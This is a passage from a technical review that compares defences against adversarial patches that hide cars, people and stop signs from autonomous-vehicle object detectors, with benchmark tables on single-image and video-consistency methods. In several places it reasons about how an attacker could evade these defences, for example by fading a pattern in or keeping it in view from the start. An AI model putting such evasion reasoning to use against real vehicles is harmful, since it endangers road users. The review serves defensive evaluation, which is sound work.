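The adversarially trained detector lost almost half its accuracy against patches optimised for longer than those in training. It also scored higher on images with random-noise patches (95.4%) than on clean images. Chiang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat a patch as a sign of a person, because every person in the training images wore one.

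The learned mask still worked when the attacker optimised against it directly. LGS had an easier test, with patches optimised against the undefended detector. When the researchers made those patches smoother, the LGS score at 100 steps dropped from 73.3% to 58.5%, while the learned mask stayed at about 89%. The mask worked less well on patches unlike those in training. Moving the patches to the bottom of the person, halving their size or changing their proportions to 2:1 lowered its score from 88.6% to between 81% and 83%. It also failed on some very small people and on patches that overlapped one another. In a street trial with a printed patch, it worked in most cases, but the paper gives no rate.

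*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar network to estimate the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch, and marks those above 0.5. The software then widens the marked area by a few pixels, because a leftover rim can still mislead the detector, and fills it with the average colour of the image dataset.

The yes-or-no threshold makes adaptive attacks harder. To optimise a patch, the attacker needs to know how a small change in each pixel alters the final error, but most small changes don't alter the threshold's output. The standard solution is to keep the threshold when computing the output but replace it with a smooth curve when calculating each pixel's effect on the error. Xu and colleagues first trained their network on patches aimed only at the detector, then on patches that used this method to attack both the detector and the network.

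On the VOC collection, the attack cut the detector's score from 76.4% to 10.9%. PatchZero raised it to 66.1%, or to 60.0% against the adaptive attack. A perfect mask would have given 68.8%, so about half of the drop from 76.4% to 60.0% came from the covered parts of the image. PatchZero's other failures included a patch whose texture resembled the background.

### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

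An attacker can also use an image generator to make pictures of, for example, a dog or a cartoon figure, and search them for one that misleads the detector. NAPGuard addresses these natural-looking patches. It is itself an object detector, trained to draw boxes around adversarial patches. Its training emphasises the features that make a patch adversarial, and when it runs, it suppresses features that only make the patch look natural. The software then blanks out the boxes, which are always rectangular and so fit a round or dog-shaped patch less well.

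### Training the detector to ignore the patch

Unlike all the removal methods, adversarial training adds no running time. But it lowers accuracy on clean images in many tests, and the model tends to learn only the patches in the training set.

Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues, in *KDAT* (2025), tried to avoid both with a teacher and a student. They copy a finished detector. The teacher copy stays fixed and processes clean images, while the student copy processes the same images with and without patches and learns to match the teacher's results. Four terms measure the mismatch:

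- the error of the student's boxes compared with the correct ones;
- the difference between the two copies' internal features;
- the difference between their class probabilities for the same area of the image;
- the difference in one further quantity that depends on the detector's design, such as its scores for whether an area contains any object.

For the internal features, the teacher receives images with a black rectangle in place of the patch. The student therefore learns to treat the patch as a blank area instead of predicting what is behind it.

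In the best-known result, from a test of printed patches on retail products, the detector's mAP on attacked images rose from 56.8% to 78.8%, while its score on clean images fell from 96.9% to 95.6%. However, the test collection contains only 30 attacked images, and none shows a road. On pedestrian photographs, KDAT beat the other defences on eight of ten patches, including three natural-looking ones that it had not been trained on. On the other two, LGS and a segmentation method called PAD did better.

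KDAT only slightly increases the computation needed for an adaptive attack. Optimising a patch against the trained detector took 351 steps on average instead of 325 for Faster R-CNN, and 426 instead of 384 for DETR. An increase of about a tenth is no obstacle to an attacker who computes a pattern once and prints it.

### Why time in view matters less than distance

All these methods process each frame separately, so a pattern that stays in view is no harder for them to remove. Xu and colleagues tested this indirectly on 202 short videos of human actions, keeping the patch in the same place in every frame. The patch covered 10% of the frame, and the attack targeted the defence as well as the classifier. The undefended classifier got every video wrong. With PatchZero it got 76.2% right, compared with 94.6% on clean videos.

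The defence gains little from extra time either, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. As the car approaches, the pattern grows in the image, which changes the texture that the defence measures. For example, if a patch has stripes 3 centimetres wide and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, each stripe is one pixel wide at 30 metres, and a 15-pixel LGS block spans fifteen stripes. At 5 metres, each stripe is six pixels wide and the block spans two or three. The block then contains about a sixth as many edges, so its mean gradient is also about a sixth as large. Because LGS uses a fixed threshold, it could find the patch from afar and lose it close up. Trained networks have no such threshold, but their performance depends on the range of pattern sizes in their training images.

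### The 2025 re-evaluation

The results so far come from the inventors of each method, who chose their own patches and settings. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested eleven defences in the same way. The researchers used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, most designed to hide people. They pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs from INRIA and COCO, which gave 94,000 images. For hiding attacks, they put the patch on every person in the photograph. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector but, in the main test, not of the defence.

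The table gives average precision (the one-class version of mAP) for the class "person", in per cent. "Worst case" is the lowest score for any pairing of attack and detector.

| Defence | What it looks for | Clean images | Attacked, mean | Attacked, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.7 | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | Areas that a network trained on clean images reconstructs badly | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
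| PAD | Areas unrelated to their surroundings in content and texture | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Boxes around patches | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Steep gradients | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | "Patch" as an extra object class | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | Patch pixels, completed to a shape | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | High entropy | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong signals inside the detector | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 |
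| DIFFender | Differences found with an image generator | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard have nearly the same average scores, but their worst-case scores differ by up to 15 points. The worst case is the better measure because an attacker can choose the patch. NutNet is also among the faster methods, while PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for use in a vehicle.

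LGS came fourth despite its age. To help it, the researchers blanked out the areas it found instead of smoothing them, since most newer attacks already tend to produce smooth patches. They tested the remaining two defences, which are certified, separately with one or two patches of limited size. ObjectSeeker reached 69.2% on one detector with a single patch, while NutNet and NAPGuard, which offer no guarantee, reached 87.4%.

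How accurately a defence located the patch was a poor predictor of how well it protected the detector. NAPGuard's masks matched the true patch areas best by a wide margin, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose masks were only average. Covering half of a patch may be enough to break its effect, and a mask that extends onto the person can hide the person from the detector. The defences located larger patches more accurately, but the detector found fewer of the people wearing them, probably because less of each person remained visible.

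Natural-looking patches were hard to find and got past most of the defences, but they were also much weaker. Against one with a dog motif, SAC changed the detectors' score by less than 0.1 points, while NAPGuard raised it by 8 points and PAD by 10. Without any defence, the detectors scored 73.5% against the dog patch, compared with 33.9% against a classic patch that looks like noise.

Removal can also help against patches that create false objects. When a patch was designed to look like a person to the detector, PAD and NutNet reduced the false person's score to zero on all six detectors tested. SAC had little effect on most of the detectors, and Ad-YOLO made the problem worse on five.

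### Attacks aimed at the defence

An adaptive attacker can defeat LGS by penalising roughness when optimising the patch, and SAC also proved easy to bypass. Jedi and Zmask resisted adaptive attacks better. According to the benchmark, a patch works partly because of its high entropy and the strong internal signals it produces in the network, so an attacker who suppresses them to avoid detection also weakens the patch.

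PAD's performance barely dropped, but the attack on it was also weaker. PAD relies on a large segmentation model, and the researchers could not compute gradients through it. They instead attacked PAD indirectly, by requiring the patch to blend in with its surroundings. The result may therefore reflect the difficulty of optimising the attack more than the strength of the defence. Chiang and colleagues raise the same concern about earlier defences that only hid the gradients and failed once attackers knew how they worked.

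### The same defence against ten kinds of patch

The comparison in *AdROD* includes signs, traffic lights and cars, which tests on pedestrian photographs leave out. The researchers pasted ten kinds of patch into photographs and road images, attacking one object per image, and ran a small YOLO detector with several existing defences. An attack counted as successful if the detector missed the object, gave it the wrong label or placed its box badly. The table shows the percentage of images in which the attack succeeded. RP₂, FTE and SysAdv are published stop-sign attacks.

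| Object and patch | No defence | LGS | SAC | Jedi | Adversarial training on stop signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP₂ | 70.1 | 49.0 | 70.1 | 67.8 | 15.3 |
| Stop sign, FTE | 85.1 | 64.4 | 85.1 | 78.9 | 18.7 |
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8 | 52.1 | 72.8 | 65.5 | 19.0 |
| Stop sign, smooth SysAdv | 37.5 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 48.3 | 9.3 |
| Person, rectangular | 68.5 | 56.3 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 67.6 |
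| Person, square | 58.7 | 29.8 | 12.4 | 33.2 | 64.6 |
| Traffic light, flush | 44.3 | 16.7 | 5.7 | 26.1 | 23.4 |
| Traffic light, wide | 72.9 | 35.1 | 13.1 | 54.7 | 48.3 |
| Car, fixed position | 91.3 | 64.8 | 64.4 | 88.2 | 61.4 |
| Car, free position | 86.8 | 66.7 | 53.4 | 87.3 | 50.4 |

SAC cut the success of square patches on people from 58.7% to 12.4%, but its results on stop signs equal those without a defence in all four rows, probably because it did not recognise these patches at all. KDAT's test with retail products supports this explanation, since SAC left the score there unchanged at 56.8%. SAC's apparent advantage in the benchmark, that it does little harm on clean images, is therefore partly due to how seldom it masks anything.

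Adversarial training on stop signs protected stop signs far better than any of the other defences, including against the smooth patch. With this training, attacks on cars still succeeded more than 50% of the time, the success rate of rectangular patches on people barely changed, and that of square patches on people rose. A manufacturer could train on signs, cars and people together, but would still have to anticipate the kinds of patch attackers might use.

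LGS reduced the attack's success rate in nine of ten rows, but never below 16%. It also lowered the detector's mAP on clean COCO images from 56.2% to 47.2%. On the smooth stop-sign patch, LGS and Jedi both did worse than no defence, presumably because they damaged the rest of the image while missing the patch. The rough patch still succeeded more often than the smooth one against either defence, so an attacker would choose the rough one. Smoothing weakened the patch more than it helped it evade the defences, whereas in the pedestrian test by Chiang and colleagues the smoother patch was stronger against LGS. How much effectiveness a patch loses by evading a texture test seems to vary with the object and the attack.

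### Patches missing from the training data

More varied training should help a defence that fails because it has never encountered a certain kind of patch, and the 2025 benchmark supports this for some designs. Retraining SAC on part of the benchmark's collection raised its score from 4.2% to 71.3% on one attack left out of the training and from 34.3% to 64.5% on another. NAPGuard gained about 21 points on both, but Ad-YOLO gained only 4 points on the first and remained at 22.4%.

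In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) measured how well classifiers trained to detect one patch detect others. They pasted ten published patches into photographs and trained simple classifiers to decide whether an image contained a patch. When the test images showed the same patch as the training images, the best classifier was right 99% of the time. When they showed one of the other nine, the best average accuracy was 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet. These averages came from a different classifier, because those that did best on familiar patches lost the most accuracy on new ones. Adding image noise lowered accuracy by another 5 to 6 points.

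These figures don't separate missed patches from false alarms, which have very different consequences in a car. Kumar and Agarwal also report that YOLOv8's mAP fell from 36.7% to 33.4% with patches alone, and to 15.9% with patches and noise together. They give no detector score for noise alone, so it is unclear how much of the larger drop the patches caused.

### From pasted patches to an approaching car

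Pasting patches into images digitally lets researchers change the patch and keep the rest of the image the same, which makes comparisons between textures, shapes and objects trustworthy. If a defence misses a clean, sharply rendered patch on a stop sign in hundreds of photographs, there is little reason to expect it to find the printed version.

Success on image benchmarks is harder to generalise to the road. Printing and blur weaken the attack, but they can also remove some of the fine texture that LGS and Jedi use to find patches, and it is not obvious whether they weaken the attack or the defence more.

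Two tests with printed patches give some indication of how these methods perform outside digital images. For the 2025 benchmark, researchers printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres. Methods that had done well on pasted patches generally did well again, except PAD, which often mistook people for patches and masked them. In KDAT's retail test, PAD, which came second in the digital ranking, did worse than no defence. It lowered the score from 56.8% to 49.3% on attacked images and from 96.9% to 64.9% on clean ones. Adversarial training did even worse on the attacked images, scoring 31.3%.

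In the phone test, the defences performed worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on, which is how a driver usually sees a sign or the car in front. Without a defence, detection improved with distance, from about 60% at the closest range to 85% at 9 metres, the longest distance tested. A firm stop from 40 km/h takes 14 metres, so the test covers only distances at which the car must already be braking.

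Image benchmarks also test many separate scenes rather than following one scene over time. With SAC as the defence, square patches still succeeded on 12.4% of people, about 53 of 426, each in a different photograph. The benchmark does not measure whether those 53 would stay hidden from an approaching car for many frames or be detected again within a few.

An attack's success rate can also vary with distance, which a single percentage does not show. The SysAdv stop-sign patch succeeded in 72.8% of still images without a defence. When *AdROD* tested a printed copy from an approaching vehicle, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres. It then succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, all frames between 8 and 4 metres, and 46% of frames under 4 metres.

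## Recorded driving video and the comparison of each frame with earlier ones

Driving video lets a defence compare a suspicious frame with earlier ones, which is impossible with a single image. A car that was 20 metres ahead half a second ago should still be nearby, so its sudden disappearance is a warning sign. Several defences rely on this continuity. Researchers usually test them by using software to insert patterns into recorded drives, so the road, traffic and weather are real and only the pattern is simulated.

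### ADAV, step by step

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) describes ADAV, a defence against patches that make a detector miss most or all of the objects in view, not just the object that carries the patch. The paper's detector is YOLOv5s, a small model that proposes 25,200 candidate boxes per image before it discards most of them.

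1. The software keeps the detector's raw outputs from the last half-second in a queue.
2. For each new frame, it calculates the mean squared error between the current output and the one from half a second earlier. Between two clean frames this error averaged 25.5, with a standard deviation of 6.2. When only the later frame contained a patch, it averaged 46.9, with a standard deviation of 4.7. An error above a tuned threshold raises an alarm.
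3. After an alarm, the software calculates how strongly each pixel contributes to the error. This is the gradient of the error with respect to the image, computed with a variant that keeps only positive contributions. It adds up the gradients in overlapping windows of 20 × 20 pixels to give each window a suspicion score.
4. It paints a neutral colour over every window whose score exceeds x̃ + λQ, where x̃ is the median score in that image, Q the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) and λ a tuned constant.
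5. The detector runs again on the repainted image, and the new output joins the queue. If there was no alarm, the original output joins the queue unchanged.

A false alarm in step 2 often does little harm, because a clean image may have no windows that stand out in step 4.

### What ADAV achieved on recorded drives

Mu took 100 dashcam videos from the BDD100K collection, each 40 seconds long at 30 frames per second, and made a copy of each with an adversarial patch added. The patch appeared at a random moment between 1 and 10 seconds in and stayed until the end. It drifted between random points while growing and shrinking between 0.2 and 2 times the size used in training.

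| Defence | mAP, attacked video | mAP, clean video | Frames per second, attacked | Frames per second, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 46% | 63 | 63 |
| LGS | 30% | 38% | 35 | 35 |
| JPEG compression | 23% | 41% | 8 | 8 |
| Universal defence frame (a fixed border around the image) | 20% | 43% | 62 | 63 |
| ADAV | 36% | 44% | 20 | 56 |

ADAV recovered 14 of the 24 points lost to the patch and reduced accuracy on clean video less than any of the other defences did. Its speed depends on whether it raises an alarm. On the graphics processor used in the test, it could process only 20 attacked frames per second, while the videos were recorded at 30. A brief pattern would cause a short delay, but a persistent one could slow perception for the whole encounter.

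The alarm's true positive rate was 95% for patches above 0.8 times the training size and 52% for smaller ones. Mu considers the smaller patches less important because they are weaker. But a patch at 0.8 times the training size already covers about 6% of the image. For a camera with a 1,000-pixel focal length and a 1280 × 720 image, the entire rear of a car covers that much only within about 7 metres, which is too close to stop from 40 km/h with firm braking. A patch that hides only the car carrying it can be dangerous at a much smaller apparent size. Because Mu's patches suppressed detections across the scene, a patch that hides one car would also change far fewer of the 25,200 candidate boxes than they did, and so would produce a smaller error in step 2.

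Mu doesn't give a false positive rate. If the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked frames, the reported accuracy of 88% and precision of 83% (the share of alarms that were correct) imply that about 20% of clean frames raised an alarm. The small loss of speed on clean video suggests that the rate was lower there.

### Two approaches to the same car

Suppose a vehicle drives at 40 km/h towards a parked car whose tailgate screen can show a pattern that hides it from the detector. ADAV's reference is 15 frames old, or half a second at 30 frames per second, so it was recorded when the vehicle was 5.6 metres further back.

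In the first approach, the screen stays dark until the vehicle is 25 metres away. The reference frame comes from 30.6 metres, where the detector still found the parked car. At 25 metres, the detector no longer draws a box around the car, and if this changes the output enough, ADAV raises an alarm and covers the pattern. Half a second later, at 19.4 metres, the reference is the repaired output from 25 metres, so the defence can keep working after the last clean frame has passed.

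In the second approach, the screen shows the pattern from the start. The detector would otherwise first find the parked car at, say, 50 metres, but the pattern keeps the car out of the output there, just as it did in the earlier output at 55.6 metres. The same is true at 40, 30 and 20 metres. The two outputs agree every time, so ADAV never raises an alarm.

ADAV assumes that the first half-second of video is clean, but the second approach defeats it even when this is true. The vehicle may have set off minutes earlier on an empty road and have a queue full of correct outputs. But the defence also needs the detector to have found this particular object before the pattern took effect, because it reacts only when a detected object disappears.

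Some persistent patterns meet this condition. The printed SysAdv patch in *AdROD* had no effect on the detector until the vehicle was 12 metres from the stop sign, which would have given ADAV good reference frames. But a pattern that takes effect so late also leaves the car more time to react before the attack begins.

Mu tested only the first kind of approach, since every attacked video began with at least one second of clean footage. Mu suggests cleaning the first half-second with a method such as LGS when a drive starts with a pattern in view, but doesn't test this. LGS would be a weak starting point, since it raised the score on attacked video only from 22% to 30%.

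The queue also creates a risk in the first approach. If ADAV misses the pattern in one frame, it stores the faulty output as clean. Fifteen frames later, it uses that output as the reference. The new faulty output matches it, so ADAV raises no alarm and stores the new output as clean too. The high true positive rate for large patches suggests that this was rare in Mu's videos, although the patch there kept changing size and position.

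Mu reports no test against an adaptive attack. The paper argues that patches with changing content must still pass the consistency check, but a screen could fade a pattern in over several seconds, slowly enough that the change within each half-second stays below the threshold. Such a test matters because *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that adaptive attacks bypassed many patch defences.

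### How long the errors last

How long a pattern's effect lasts determines whether a reference frame from half a second earlier is clean. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) measured this duration for three driving systems built on vision-language models. Attacks lasted about six to eight consecutive frames on average, or more than three seconds, so a reference from half a second earlier would usually have been attacked too. The study concludes that requiring agreement among three to five frames would not stop such attacks.

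*AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks pedestrian detectors in roadside cameras, found shorter runs of missed detections. In simulated video, YOLOv2 lost the pedestrian for a median of about 11 consecutive frames and a maximum of about 29. At 30 frames per second, a 15-frame gap would be longer than the median run but shorter than the longest ones. A longer gap would avoid more attacked frames, but the scene would also change more in that time, making it harder to tell whether an attack or a change in the scene caused a disagreement between frames.

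### Optical flow and the pattern that moves correctly

ADAV compares outputs without correcting for movement between the two frames. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019), an earlier method, corrects for it using optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each pixel has moved. It shifts the pixels of an earlier frame along the flow to produce a pseudo-frame, a prediction of the current frame, and then runs the detector on both the pseudo-frame and the actual current frame.

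For each box in the pseudo-frame, AdvIT finds the current box that overlaps it most, ignoring labels. The overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area of the two boxes. The average of these overlaps is the consistency score:

c = (1/M) Σᵢ maxⱼ IoU(Pᵢ, Tⱼ)

Here P₁ to P_M are the boxes in the pseudo-frame, the Tⱼ are the boxes in the current frame, and IoU is the overlap. A low score means the current frame is probably adversarial. An object missing from the current frame lowers the score, but an extra false box does not.

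In the main tests, Xiao and colleagues computed faint noise separately for each frame. Such noise depends on exact pixel values, so shifting the pixels destroys its effect. For object detection, AdvIT scored 97–100% at separating clean from attacked frames, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Stronger noise was harder to detect. When the limit on the noise rose from 2 to 32 brightness levels out of 255, the score with one earlier frame fell from 98.3% to 83.5%. With five earlier frames, the score at the higher limit was 95.2%.

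The check takes between 0.03 and 0.4 seconds, so at 20 frames per second only the fastest version keeps up with the camera. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) points out that the check also only raises an alarm and does not restore the correct detections. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) presents a related method that attempts a repair, but it rebuilds attacked frames from clean neighbouring ones, and a persistent pattern leaves no clean frames to use.

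Xiao and colleagues did test an adaptive attack. Its noise E had to fool the detector on the current frame, X_t + E, and also on pseudo-frames of the form

warp(X_{t−i}, R(X_{t−i}, X_t + E) + α)

where R estimates the flow, α is random noise that the defender adds to it, and X_{t−i} is a frame from i steps earlier. Detection rates hardly changed. But the earlier frame in this formula is clean. The attacker could affect the pseudo-frame only by distorting the flow, which moves clean pixels to the wrong places but cannot add a pattern to them.

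A printed pattern does not have this limitation, because it is already in the earlier frame. It moves with the object that carries it, so a correct flow estimate transfers it into the pseudo-frame. If the pattern hides a car in both the current frame and the pseudo-frame, the two frames pass AdvIT's consistency check without the attacker having to interfere with the flow. A universal patch, designed to work in any scene and at many sizes, should also survive the small distortions that the shift introduces. Xiao and colleagues did not test such a patch, so this objection is based on how the method works, not on a measured failure.

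*Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) provides indirect evidence for this. In patched images, the strongest signals in the first layer of a detection network were concentrated in one small area, with a single cluster in about 86% of cases. In video, that area moved along the optical flow.

Their defence, Themis, uses this regularity to follow a patch instead of looking for an inconsistency. In selected key frames, it searches for the cluster, covers candidate areas and checks whether the detections change. In a test of the principle, covering these areas raised the detection rate for patched objects from 17.9% to 72.8%. Between key frames, Themis uses the flow to predict where the patch has moved, which saves most of the computation. It does not need earlier frames without the patch, and a pattern that stays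 in view is easier to follow. Its weak point is the key-frame search, because a patch missed there stays uncovered until the next key frame.

An attacker can also target the flow estimate. *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019) found that patches covering around 1% of the image strongly affected one common type of flow network, while classical methods were more robust. A badly wrong flow estimate would tend to make the two frames that AdvIT compares inconsistent, which would trigger its alarm. Themis is more vulnerable, because a wrong estimate could make it cover the wrong part of the image.

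### Waiting for three suspicious frames

Another method makes its comparison within each frame and uses time only to decide when to raise an alarm. *Weighted Average Precision* (Li and Velipasalar, 2020) and the version of Chai, Lu and Velipasalar's paper presented at the image-processing conference ICIP in 2021 start from the tracker's tolerance for brief errors.

The software makes a copy of each frame with fewer brightness levels and runs the detector on both versions. A distance measure compares the two sets of boxes and gives less weight to small ones, which often change even in clean images. The alarm sounds only if the distance exceeds a threshold in three consecutive frames. The three-frame requirement comes from the tracker attack by Jia and colleagues, which can succeed within three frames, so the track may already be damaged when the alarm sounds.

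In tests on driving images with digitally added noise, requiring three frames raised accuracy from 72.1% to 85.4% for an optimised attack, from 69.5% to 74.6% for random noise, and from 68.1% to 73.8% for brightness changes. The benefit for the optimised attack is uncertain, because the preprint also reports about 84% for a single-frame check with what appears to be the same setting.

This method doesn't need a clean past frame, and a persistent pattern would give it many consecutive frames to examine, but the pattern must lose its effect in the copy. The best setting reduced 256 brightness levels to 128, which can disrupt faint noise but hardly changes a high-contrast print designed to survive shadows and camera noise. The preprint discusses adaptive attacks but doesn't test any. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues propose a motion check instead, and criticise existing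 defences more broadly for being limited to specific ways of injecting noise.

### Detectors that combine frames internally

Some detectors receive several frames at once and learn to combine them. This helps them detect objects that are temporarily hidden, and it might also help against adversarial patterns. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does, using a network that takes four frames half a second apart. Separate layers process each frame, and shared layers then combine the results to predict the bounding boxes for the last frame.

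The researchers knew the network fully and optimised a single patch, covering about 1% of the image, for all sequences. They added it to all four frames. The table shows average precision for cars in two driving image datasets, KITTI and nuScenes.

| Images | Training | No patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Ordinary | 74.8% | 13.6% |
| KITTI | With patches | 66.5% | 52.2% |
| nuScenes | Ordinary | 73.2% | 6.2% |
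| nuScenes | With patches | 74.0% | 61.9% |

Combining frames did not protect the ordinary network. Adversarial training helped much more, even against new patches optimised for the retrained network, but it took five times as long as ordinary training.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues also attacked only some of the four frames, using faint noise over the whole image instead of a patch. With noise in all four KITTI frames, average precision fell from 74.8% to 2.1%. Noise in the oldest frame alone, optimised for that frame, lowered it to 58.5%. Attacks on the frames just before the current one did the most damage, while an attack on the current frame alone was significantly weaker. So an attacker can fool such a network without controlling its entire input, although a persistent pattern would usually appear in every frame.

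Newer detectors, such as BEVFormer and Sparse4D-v3, carry information forward in a memory instead of reprocessing a fixed number of frames. BEVFormer maintains a bird's-eye-view map of features and updates it with every frame. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) inserted a virtual traffic cone into nuScenes recordings and optimised its colours to hide it from BEVFormer. They kept the cone in one place on the road, so its appearance changed realistically as the recorded vehicle moved.

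The experiment separates the effect of the current frame from that of earlier frames. The current frame always showed the adversarial cone, while earlier frames showed either the same cone or one in ordinary colours. An attack counted as successful if BEVFormer's confidence in a cone it would otherwise have detected fell below 0.3. The attack succeeded in 71% of cases with ordinary earlier frames and 86% with adversarial ones. Ordinary earlier frames therefore prevented only a small share of failures, so a pattern that appears suddenly can still fool the detector.

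The effect depended strongly on distance. A version optimised for several viewing angles at 6.5 metres gave a mean confidence of 0.07 at that distance but 0.60 at 10 metres. An approaching car would therefore often have detected the cone correctly before the attack began to work. *SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) placed adversarial objects beside other vehicles and degraded several bird's-eye-view detectors from various angles and distances.

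### Learning from a past that is already corrupted

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) address the assumption that past frames are clean in *RESBev*. Their add-on predicts the current bird's-eye-view features from the previous ones and the vehicle's own movement. It then keeps mainly the information from the current frame that fits the prediction. In training, the current frame is always corrupted and the previous one is sometimes corrupted, so the network also learns to recover when both are.

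The researchers corrupted 50 consecutive frames and used each repaired result as the history for the next. The score below is the overlap between predicted and true vehicle areas on the map. The model tested, LSS, scores 33.0% on clean images.

| Noise attack | No defence | RESBev, after 1 frame | RESBev, after 50 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one optimisation step) | 10.3% | 28.4% | 28.1% |
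| PGD (several steps) | 9.2% | 31.5% | 30.8% |
| C&W (absent from training) | 8.8% | 30.8% | 30.1% |

Errors hardly accumulated, which makes this the most encouraging result on persistence among the video defences. Recovery was less complete on SimpleBEV, a more accurate model, where RESBev reached 31–32% under the first two attacks compared with 56% on clean images. The noise covered the whole image but was faint, at most 4 of 255 brightness levels for FGSM and PGD and 16 for C&W. A patch can change its pixels completely and hide one object in every frame. Zhuo and colleagues didn't test patches, so it is unclear whether the prediction would restore a car that the detector had missed in every earlier frame.

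### What an inserted pattern leaves out

Adding a pattern to recorded video with software leaves out several effects that matter to a defence that compares frames. Mu's patch, for instance, drifted across the image without being attached to any object. A real pattern on a parked car stays fixed to the bodywork, looks steadily larger as the camera approaches and disappears behind passing traffic. *MotionPatch* (2026) notes that overlaid patches can look out of place, and instead renders patterned clothing on moving pedestrians in reconstructed street scenes, with more realistic lighting and occlusion.

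Printing or displaying a pattern changes it. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and screens distort colours, as in the experiment by Chahe and colleagues. Cui and colleagues leave manufacturing and tests with real sensors to future work.

Glare could help or hurt a defence. Sunlight on a glossy printed patch may wash out the pattern for a few frames, letting the detector find the car and giving ADAV the clean reference it needs. A similar reflection on an ordinary car can make the detector briefly miss the car and cause a false alarm. A digital patch with constant brightness produces neither effect.

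Recorded video also cannot show how an autonomous car would have reacted to the pattern. If the pattern hides a parked car, the autonomous car may keep its speed where the human driver in the recording braked, and its camera would soon capture different images from those in the recording. If the pattern creates a false stop sign, the car may stop in front of it and keep it in view indefinitely. Every frame in the queue would then contain the pattern at nearly the same size, which never happens in a recording of a car driving past.

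## Experiments that compare tasks, cameras and sensors at the same moment

A defence that compares the current frame with an earlier one fails if the pattern was already in the earlier frame. Comparing two outputs from the same moment avoids this problem. The software can run two different models on one image, compare overlapping cameras, or compare a camera with lidar. Suppose a screen on a parked car's tailgate hides the car from the detector the whole time the autonomous vehicle is approaching. If another model, camera or lidar still finds the car, its output disagrees with the detector's in every frame, including the first.

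To pass a check that compares two tasks, cameras or sensors, an attacker has to fool both in matching ways. In a hiding attack, both must miss the same car, and in a misclassification attack, both must give the same wrong label. As with an ensemble, the added difficulty depends on how often the two fail together, and an attacker can optimise the pattern against both.

### Comparing boxes with outlines

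Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which labels each object and outlines it pixel by pixel. A box and an outline match if they have the same label and overlap by more than a set amount, such as 50%. If the detector finds N_det objects, the segmentation model finds N_seg, and M of them match, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of M/N_det and M/N_seg. This simplifies to

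C = 2M / (N_det + N_seg)

With ten boxes, eight outlines and six matches, the score is 12/18, or 0.67. The software raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

The researchers took 1,000 road images from BDD100K and attacked six detectors and five segmentation models in turn. The attack added faint noise to the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. They tested all 30 pairs of a detector and a segmentation model. Their main measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is chance. The AUC exceeded 85% for every pair and reached 99.9% for the best pairs.

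One of the best pairs of models detected 99.9% of attacked images at its chosen threshold. Chen and colleagues don't report the false positive rate at that threshold, but they warn generally that a high threshold, such as 0.75, causes false alarms. The two models together process 20 frames per second, just enough for a camera running at that rate.

An adaptive attack targeted both models at once and also rewarded agreement between their outputs. The table shows its effect on one pair of models, with mAP in per cent.

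| Target of the attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation model | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both, with a reward for agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Even with the greatest weight on agreement, the AUC was 95%. But this attack disrupted detections across the whole image, and it is hard to make two models produce the same large set of errors. Hiding one car is much easier, because both models only have to miss the same object.

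The score also barely changes when one object goes missing in a busy scene. If both models find the same ten objects and a pattern then hides one from the detector, the score drops from 1 to 18/19, or about 0.95, which is still above the table's average for clean images. Checking each object separately would avoid this problem.

The pairs of models that did best against noise had similar architectures, even though attacks transferred easily between them. Noise aimed at one detector cut its mAP from 30.2% to 0.18% and that of a similar segmentation model from 19.8% to 1.5%. The check still worked because the two models produced different false objects. If a hiding attack transferred, however, similar models would both miss the car, and their outputs would agree. These pairs might therefore do worst against a hiding patch, but the study did not test this.

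The researchers also printed a stop sign with a published attack design and drove towards it from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found the sign, and the system logged an alarm. This is evidence that the check can work with a real pattern that stays in view, but the paper reports no detection rate for the drive, and the attack targeted only the detector.

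### Rebuilding an object from its parts

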